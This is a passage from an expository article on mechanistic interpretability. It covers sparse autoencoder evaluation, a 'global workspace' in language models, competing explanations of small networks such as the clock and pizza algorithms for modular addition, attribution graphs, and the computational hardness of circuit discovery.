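TopK and BatchTopK had almost identical stability in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2. The two studies used different data, but the contrast suggests that methods with similar stability across seeds can differ in how well they recover the true features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In the most successful of these, every dictionary entry had to stay within 37 degrees of the random direction it started from. They trained both kinds on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and on Llama 3 8B. The scores were close:

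| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting an entry's activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit would move Paris to Japan but leave its people speaking French.

These results undermine the tests more than the dictionaries. Training can still change an entry considerably if it can turn by 37 degrees. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6. The score on the concept test hardly changed, probably because some of the 73,728 random directions will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as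 a rejection of SAEs.

As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable entries nearly disappeared, but a language model could still write descriptions that predicted when many of the remaining entries were active. Stability was therefore the better sign that an SAE had found something GPT-2 had learned.

### The shape of a population's activity

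A list of entries doesn't show how they relate to one another. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 dictionary entries whose combined activity places the days of the week in a circle. If the days were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about 51 degrees apart, and "two days later" would be a turn of about 103 degrees from any day. Someone who studied a separate entry for each day could easily miss that rule.

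Neuroscientists turned to population geometry, the arrangement of many neurons' joint activity, for similar reasons. Hu and colleagues describe a gradual shift from studying what single cells respond to towards studying how a whole population carries information and changes state over time. Geometry also avoids the problem in the first example, because rotating a set of points doesn't change the distances or angles between them.

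Stretching the activations can change the angles between them without changing the output. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the weight applied to it, (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), the weights become (1, 0), and the output is still 6. The angle between the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) shrinks from 53 degrees to 47. Similar-looking points may also have quite different effects, depending on which differences the next layer uses. An orderly shape is the wrong unit of description if moving an activation along it has no effect on the output, or if a few units account for the behaviour just as well.

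### A workspace in a language model

The most ambitious recent choice of unit comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and specialised, but a small amount of information at any moment enters a shared "workspace", where many other processes can use it, including those that produce speech. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that something plays a similar role in Anthropic's models.

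They began by looking for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

which is how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in layer ℓ changes slightly. They averaged this over the current and later positions in 1,000 prompts, so that it would reflect the model's general tendencies rather than one sentence. Combining *J_ℓ* with the weights that produce the model's word scores gives one direction for every token in its vocabulary. The "J-space" consists of activations that a small number of these directions can build.

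The directions affected the model's reasoning as well as what it said. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the language's word for hello and named the franc as the old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. After the researchers suppressed the J-space more broadly, the model remained fluent but had trouble with complex reasoning. Anthropic puts this more strongly in its public summary, writing that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

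Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture. They also describe limits to their unit. There are more vocabulary tokens than dimensions, so the same activation can be divided into these directions in many ways. They call their limit on how many directions may be active "somewhat arbitrary". The method finds only concepts that fit in one token, unless researchers extend it, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model.

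Anthropic invited outside comments, including one from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who are among the theory's main developers. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else and accounts for less than 10% of the variance in a layer. The model also largely lacks the recurrent activity that keeps information in the brain's workspace.

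They also point out that the study did not fully establish "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Later analyses found that the model settled on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence in its later layers, which is closer to what the theory predicts. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, though many of the 25 were aspects of the same idea.

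The swapping experiments are strong evidence that several kinds of answer depend on information carried by these directions. Dehaene and Naccache say that such an experiment "remains a dream for neuroscientists", and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. But the swaps could be explained equally well by saying only that many later parts of the model read these directions. There is weaker evidence for the workspace theory's further claims that information competes to enter the workspace and enters it suddenly.

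### Natural units or useful ones

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* asks how to carve a network "at its joints", which assumes that the network has natural parts. Some evidence supports this assumption. About half of the entries in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries recurred in nearly every run, and this regularity disappeared when the model's weights were random. In the simplest simulation, where true features existed, one type of SAE found nearly all of them and another found almost none, so poor methods could explain the poor results on real models. Parameter decomposition, which divides the weights instead of the activations, may find better parts than SAEs and leave fewer interference weights.

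Paulo and Belrose doubt that there is one correct list of features. Their dictionaries overlapped less as they grew larger, which is the opposite of what they would expect if SAEs were converging on such a list. They regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Leask and colleagues aren't sure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

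These positions are less opposed than they sound, because the right unit depends on the question. An engineer repairing a 6502 chip needs to know about transistors, while a programmer looking for a wrong sum needs to know about registers. Transistors and registers are both real parts of the chip's design, but the set of transistors that *Donkey Kong* needs is not. A trained network could likewise have natural units at several levels. Nobody has shown that it does, but the choice of units can be tested either way.

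Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit as a hypothesis. They advise researchers to specify the behaviour they want to explain, then check the levels above and below the one they chose. Researchers who find a selective unit should check whether the wider population can do the job without it, and those who find a pattern across a population should check whether a few units are enough. They should then look for what stays the same when the model's seed, training or size changes, and move to another level if their first choice doesn't hold. Hu and colleagues base this advice on past cases and don't test it on a new one.

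The Spanish passage shows how such a test could work. If one direction represents the language of the text, swapping it should change everything that depends on the language. Swapping the direction changed the model's answers about the passage but not the language in which it continued writing, so the direction is a good unit for explaining the answers but not the language of the continuation.

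## Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

Even when researchers agree on the units, two explanations of a behaviour can fit the evidence equally well. This can happen for two reasons, which people often confuse. Degeneracy means that different structures produce the same behaviour, so two networks that always give the same answers may compute them differently. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations of one network pass the same tests. Full access helps a great deal with degeneracy, because researchers can look inside each network and compare them. It helps less with non-identifiability, because the competing explanations already come from examining the network's internals.

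### One rhythm from many circuits

The best-known example of degeneracy in neuroscience, where different circuits produce the same behavior, comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. A few kinds of neurons there fire in turn to produce a steady beat called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed in 2004 that a computer model of this circuit could produce nearly the same rhythm with very different synapse strengths and cell properties. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes another set of model circuits whose neurons all fire in the same order with similar timing, although seven of the circuits' 15 parameters range over more than 94% of the allowed values. A recording of the rhythm therefore can't show which circuit produced it, but perturbing the circuit sometimes can. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics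 during function and dysfunction*, injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons can shift their timing in ways that reveal how strongly they are connected.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Artificial networks also solve the same task in different ways. A clear example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do this addition, wrapping around at 59. Two of these networks got every sum right and represented the numbers as points on circles, but they used the circles differently.

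A 12-hour clock makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The number 1 sits at 30 degrees, 2 at 60 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, so 1 + 2 lands at 90 degrees, the position of 3. A network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it has to use

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 1 and 2, the formulas give (0, 1), the position of 3. They multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism.

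The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees, half of 90. Every other pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. The midpoint may fall on either side of the centre, but taking absolute values makes the side irrelevant. Ordinary hidden units can compute absolute values without multiplying the inputs.

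The two algorithms also score candidate answers differently. If *w* is the angle from one number to the next, the scores for a candidate *c* are

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1. The clock then gives the same score to every pair, while the pizza's score equals the midpoint's distance from the centre:

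| Pair adding up to 3 | Midpoint | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.68, 0.68) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0 and 3 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 and 11 | (0.18, 0.18) | 1 | 0.26 |
| 5 and 10 | (−0.18, −0.18) | 1 | 0.26 |

The pizza algorithm fails on numbers that sit opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. A pizza network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues limited one such network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

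They used the scores to tell the two networks apart. One measure runs from 0, when the difference between the two inputs fully determines the correct answer's score, to 1, when the difference has no effect on it. The pizza network measured 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. They also calculated how slightly changing each input's coordinates would alter the scores. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the coordinates matters, so changing either input should have the same effect, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. They then reduced the pizza network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the clock formula about 75%. These results are strong evidence for the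 distinction because they test the arithmetic, not just the circular picture that both networks share.

Researchers can also retrain a network as often as they like, changing one thing at a time. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism each network could use, from none to all. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with a lot mostly learned the clock. Wider networks needed more attention before most of them learned the clock. Neuroscientists can compare many animals, but they can't grow the same animal again with one feature of its brain changed.

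An earlier team had correctly found the clock algorithm in a network of this kind, but the comparison also showed that other networks often work differently. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles, and 12% or less of the networks with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

How different the two algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both approximately implement the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons boosts a set of roughly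 evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that the groups boost in common. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' account, because the two algorithms describe how a group of neurons combines the inputs, while the theorem describes how the groups together determine the answer.

### One network with thousands of explanations

Clock and pizza networks are different networks, so researchers could tell them apart by comparing them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation for one network. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, so it was small enough for them to try every circuit.

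They ran each circuit by itself, without the rest of the network, and measured its circuit error:

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network agree

A circuit that agrees with the network on three of the four inputs has an error of 0.25. The search found 85 different circuits with an error of 0, and a researcher could have presented any of them as "the" XOR circuit.

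Next they looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. An AND gate is on when both its inputs are on, and an OR gate is on when at least one is. They counted an interpretation as valid if every gate's value followed from the gates before it and matched its unit's activation. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of 536 each.

A simpler XOR network shows how one circuit can have more than one:

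u = x₁ + x₂

v = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = 3u − 4v

With no inputs on, *u*, *v* and *y* are all 0. With one input on, *u* is 1, *v* is 0.5 and *y* is 1. With both on, *u* is 2, *v* is 1.5 and *y* is 0 again. XOR means "at least one, but not both", so the network needs an OR and an AND. We can treat *u* as the OR, by counting any value above 0 as on, and *v* as the AND, by counting only 1.5 as on. We can also treat *u* as the AND, by counting only 2 as on, and *v* as the OR, by counting any value above 0 as on. Both interpretations match every activation on every input. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained, one circuit had 24 valid interpretations, and the same unit was a negated AND in 12 of them and a negated OR in the other 12.

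An intervention can decide between the explanations for the simpler network. Suppose we run it on (0, 1) but replace *u* with its value from (0, 0). The output becomes 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which counts as 0 if only values above 0.5 count as 1. This change from 1 to 0 is what we should see if *u* is the OR, because we have switched it off. If *u* were the AND, it would already have been off, and the output should have stayed at 1.

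Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. There are 16 ways to choose an input to run and an input to copy from. Treating *u* as the OR correctly predicts all 16 results, for an IIA of 1, while treating it as the AND correctly predicts six, for an IIA of 0.375.

Méloux and colleagues found that even a perfect IIA did not single out one explanation of their network. They took two algorithms for XOR and tried every way of assigning each algorithm's variables to groups of units. Not counting assignments that were part of a larger one, 159 had an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

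Some of this ambiguity is less serious than the totals make it seem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If a signal passes unchanged through two layers, they would count an explanation that finds it in the first layer as incompatible with one that finds it in the second. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both passed, because a researcher who had thought of only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

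As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanation. They examined only the sparser circuits, so a full search would have found more. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment.

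Training networks to compute several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, was too big to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models. A language model has far more units, which should make the problem worse, but it also uses them for far more tasks, which might make it better. Nobody can settle this by listing every circuit in a language model, because there are too many. Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

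### Three accounts of the same network

Researchers have disagreed about networks nearly as simple as these. The task is to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. There are 120 permutations and so 14,400 ordered pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a version in which a network trains on 40% of the pairs and is tested on the other 8,640. Every permutation appears in the training pairs, but the test combinations are new, so the network can succeed only by learning the rule.

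The networks in the dispute have one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer adds two numbers, one that depends on the first permutation and one that depends on the second.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Matrices can represent permutations, so that multiplying two matrices combines their permutations. On this account, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and tests each candidate answer by undoing it and adding up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. With ordinary five-by-five matrices, that sum counts the objects that are back where they started, so the right answer scores 5 and every other answer scores 3 or less. The networks use different matrices, but the principle is the same. The account makes a precise prediction about the output scores, which Chughtai and colleagues could check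 without looking inside the network.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and came to a completely different conclusion. On their account, each hidden unit tests a simple fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it moves an object from position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first permutation moves the object from position 5 to position *k*, and the second moves whatever is in position *j* to position 1. The object gets from 5 to 1 only if *j* and *k* are the same. A unit can test this by giving positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting one value from the other:

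h = max(0, value of j − value of k)

If *j* and *k* are both 2, *h* is 2 − 2 = 0. If *j* is 2 and *k* is 4, *h* is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the object can't have gone from 5 to 1. If *j* is 4 and *k* is 2, the total is −4 and *h* is 0, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to detect this case. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, and together they identify every permutation.

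Both teams could read every weight, and both had evidence for their accounts. Stander and colleagues wrote that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that each team had described part of a larger structure. Through the network's matrices, every permutation makes a fixed set of arrows trade places. One such set is five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. Each hidden unit handles one pair of arrows. Its weights come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. But many permutations send a given arrow to the same place, so the weights take only a few different values, the pattern Stander and colleagues had noticed.

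The new account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another kind of the same size. Wu and colleagues worked out that the common kind needs at least five arrows, and so 25 units, while the rare kind needs at least ten arrows, and so 100 units. An explanation that accounts for a fact it wasn't designed to explain has more support than one that only fits the original data.

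The earlier accounts were incomplete, and a more detailed one could accommodate both sets of findings, so this dispute was not a true case of non-identifiability. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the hidden units multiply the matrices, and Stander and colleagues had left many of the weights unexplained. The standard tests had not exposed these gaps. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network to which the account could not apply, the results pointed in the same direction.

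### When the translation does the work

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how closely the effects match. In larger networks, a variable such as "at least one input is on" rarely corresponds to a single unit, so researchers use an alignment map to translate the activations into new coordinates. They replace the values of the coordinates that represent the variable with those from another input, then translate back. A common method for finding an alignment map allows only rotations and reflections of the activations.

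Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is almost uninformative without such a limit. If the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The proof depends on several conditions, most importantly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.

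Because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and output activations that make the network give that answer. The map itself then does the computation, as an overly flexible probe can.

The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but experiments produced similar results in networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task from the section on interventions, with an algorithm that checks which of two patterns the names follow. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but flexible maps still aligned the algorithm with them. The maps even reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models with random weights.

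In another test, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than how the model handles names in general. Sutter and colleagues suggest that testing maps on new material should be central to this kind of research, and their results strongly support this.

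### Whether the ties need breaking

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network has more than one explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them. Someone who needs an explanation only to predict or control a network may not need to choose either.

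That works when the explanations agree about everything the person wants to predict. The two interpretations of the simpler XOR network agree on all four inputs but disagree about 10 of the 16 swaps of *u*. Either one predicts the network's answers, but someone who planned to edit *u* would need to know which was right. Two explanations that agree on the test data may also disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers with full access can often look for a swap or an input on which rival explanations disagree, and then try it.

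Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation must do more than make useful predictions. They hold that a network has one ideal explanation, given by the structures it has learned, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

By this standard, neither gate describes *u* well, because *u* takes three values. "The number of inputs that are on" describes all three. Many of the 45,543 interpretations may exist only because Méloux and colleagues required every unit to be a logic gate, so a richer vocabulary could remove some of the ambiguity. Some would remain, because researchers would still have to choose the units in which to describe the activations. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among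 the field's open problems.

Another suggestion is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not narrow the candidates to one in their networks, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more unit than a completely different one. Simplicity works better as a safeguard against maps that do the computing themselves. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability. The linear map therefore better reflected what the model had learned. But some features may not be linear, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

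Wu and colleagues rank explanations by what they can prove about a network. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how often it is right without trying every input. They turn an explanation into a program that works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next best in the idealised network.
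3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than that difference.

If the right answer leads by 10 points and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right. If it could reduce the lead by 12, the program guarantees nothing for that input. A wrong explanation leads to a large difference and a low score, but it can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks it against the real weights. The best explanations let the program guarantee high accuracy quickly.

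Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Trying every input took 2.2 seconds per network and showed that the networks were essentially always right. The program based on arrows took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee differed from the explanation, for instance because they had no unit for some pairs of arrows. The program based on Stander and colleagues' account gave no guarantee for any network.

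A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures most of what matters for a network's accuracy. The failures also led Wu and colleagues to networks they had wrongly assumed they understood. Interventions had not singled out these networks, because all 100 networks showed the patterns that both earlier teams had reported.

A low guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because the fault may lie in how the explanation was turned into a program. Wu and colleagues concede that their assumptions may have been unnecessarily pessimistic when they did this for Stander and colleagues' account. Two explanations could also lead to equally good programs, in which case the guarantees wouldn't help choose between them.

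## Going from one behaviour to a whole model

The networks in the permutation dispute had one hidden layer and one task, and explaining most of their behaviour still took three teams. A leading language model has many layers and answers questions about almost anything. Its developers have the same full access but would need to explain far more.

### Counting the parts

Comparisons between networks and brains usually match weights to synapses or units to neurons, and the two methods can give very different ratios. Suppose a language model has 32 feed-forward layers of 16,384 units each, and every unit reads 4,096 numbers from the residual stream and writes 4,096 back. Leaving out attention, the model has 524,288 units and about 4.3 billion weights. The fruit fly brain mapped in 2024 has 139,255 neurons and 50 million connections. The model therefore has almost four times as many units as the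 fly has neurons, but 86 times as many weights as the fly has connections. The ratios differ because each unit has 8,192 weights, while a fly neuron averages about 360 connections.

Counts of weights and synapses don't measure how much there is to explain. One number can't describe a synapse's chemistry, and a language model reuses every weight for each token of text. Researchers also tend to explain features and their interactions, not single weights. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion possible pairs. That is more than four times the number of synapses in a human brain, although it compares possible connections with actual ones. Most of the pairs probably do nothing useful, but researchers still have to find out which ones matter.

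### Tracing one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) narrow the problem in *Circuit Tracing* by explaining one prompt at a time. They build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another as the model produced a single output token.

The first step is to train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input and can therefore take the layer's place. Each feature in the cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" made of more readable parts.

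Ameisen and colleagues used their largest transcoder to build a replacement for an 18-layer research model. They tested it on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same token as the original on only half of these prompts.

To close this gap for the prompt they want to explain, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes" and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the mechanism is the same, because they chose the corrections to produce the match.

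With attention fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up:

influence = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

Suppose the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model answers "Austin". A "say Austin" feature might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 1 = 3 from a "say a capital" feature, and −1 from an error node, for a total input of 4 (these numbers are invented). A researcher can interpret the contributions from the two features, but not the one from the error node.

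Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of these connections. A program therefore estimates each node's influence on the output along every path and removes the weakest. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym, where completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
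|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

People then interpret what is left by looking at texts that activate each feature, labelling the feature, and grouping features that play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph for the Dallas prompt had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a direct one from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the longer path, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state as a step towards finding the capital, because they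 ran the test on the original model and not the replacement.

A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. But by their own judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says the method would have to improve before anyone could use it on the thousands of words that modern models write while reasoning.

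### From many graphs to one account

Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Older methods could explain this step in simpler models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

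Unusual text causes a different problem. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software with its letters scrambled, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal began. A safety researcher would particularly want to explain how a model responds to that kind of input.

An attribution graph also shows only active features, although inactive ones can matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay on unless it recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan. To explain why it answers a question about him, a researcher needs to know what turned those features off. The researcher can find them by comparing his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin", but has to suspect already that familiarity matters to try that comparison.

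Even a large collection of good graphs might not combine into an account of the model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew, so dictionaries that captured more of the model made common mechanisms harder to recognise.

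The researchers had more success with addition, where they could examine all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Looking only at features active on these sums, they could interpret most of the connections. For 36 + 59, one path works out that the answer ends in 5 while others estimate its size, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

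The account of addition covers a whole family of prompts, though some details remain unexplained. Outside such narrow areas, Ameisen and colleagues found the general connections between features hard to understand, partly because of interference weights. The graphs' predictions were also less reliable over longer distances. Changing a feature had similar effects in the original model and the replacement model one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

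More people can now make such graphs, because Anthropic released a library in May 2025 for tracing circuits in models with public weights. Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation required. *CircuitLasso*, a method from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), needs computation proportional to L(L − 1), where L is the number of places in the model under study. Going from 100 places to 200 therefore takes about four times as much computation. Computers can manage that increase, but the method doesn't reduce the time people spend reading the results.

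The broadest accounts from 2026 cover much smaller models. Turner's and Braun's teams analysed language models with 2.9 million and 67 million parameters, and neither team could explain its whole model. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, observe that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

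### What fast algorithms can't guarantee

Better software might make finding circuits much quicker, but there are mathematical limits to what it can guarantee. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) assume that a researcher knows every weight and ask how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network.

One problem in interpretability is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that by itself produces the same output as the whole network on one input. A researcher can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one is harder because a network with 30 units has about a billion possible subsets of units, and one with 300 has about 10⁹⁰.

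A cleverer search can skip most of the subsets, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output, or a small set to patch, is just as hard.

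Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. A network with 100 on/off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, so even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail outside it.

In general, finding the smallest possible circuit is hard even in a shallow network, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to that size.

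These worst-case results imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on the networks people train. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. The proofs also concern simple feed-forward networks. Transformers contain such networks, so the results apply to searches among their individual units, but a search over a few hundred larger parts could still be practical.

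A circuit can be much easier to find if the requirements are relaxed. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one known unit whose removal would change it. The other units may or may not be needed. One way to find such a circuit is to list the units in any order and remove them from the front. If removing all of them changes the output, then at some point removing one more unit must change it. Repeatedly halving the range to search finds such a point among a million units in about 20 tests.

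The price is that the circuit may be much larger than necessary. Consider a network with three units:

y = min(1, a + max(0, b + c − 1))

When all three units are 1, the output is 1. Unit *a* alone is enough to produce this output, and so are *b* and *c* together. A search that removes *a* first leaves the output unchanged, but must then keep both *b* and *c*, so it misses the circuit with only one unit. Adolfi and colleagues think that common automatic searches such as ACDC, which discard parts one at a time, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why these searches give interesting results that vary so much with their settings.

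Restricting the question can also help. Testing whether any combination of 20 chosen units can be removed safely takes about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is. With 40 units it takes about a trillion. For circuits on a single input, researchers can translate the problem into a form that existing solvers can often handle in practice, even though the worst case is still hard.

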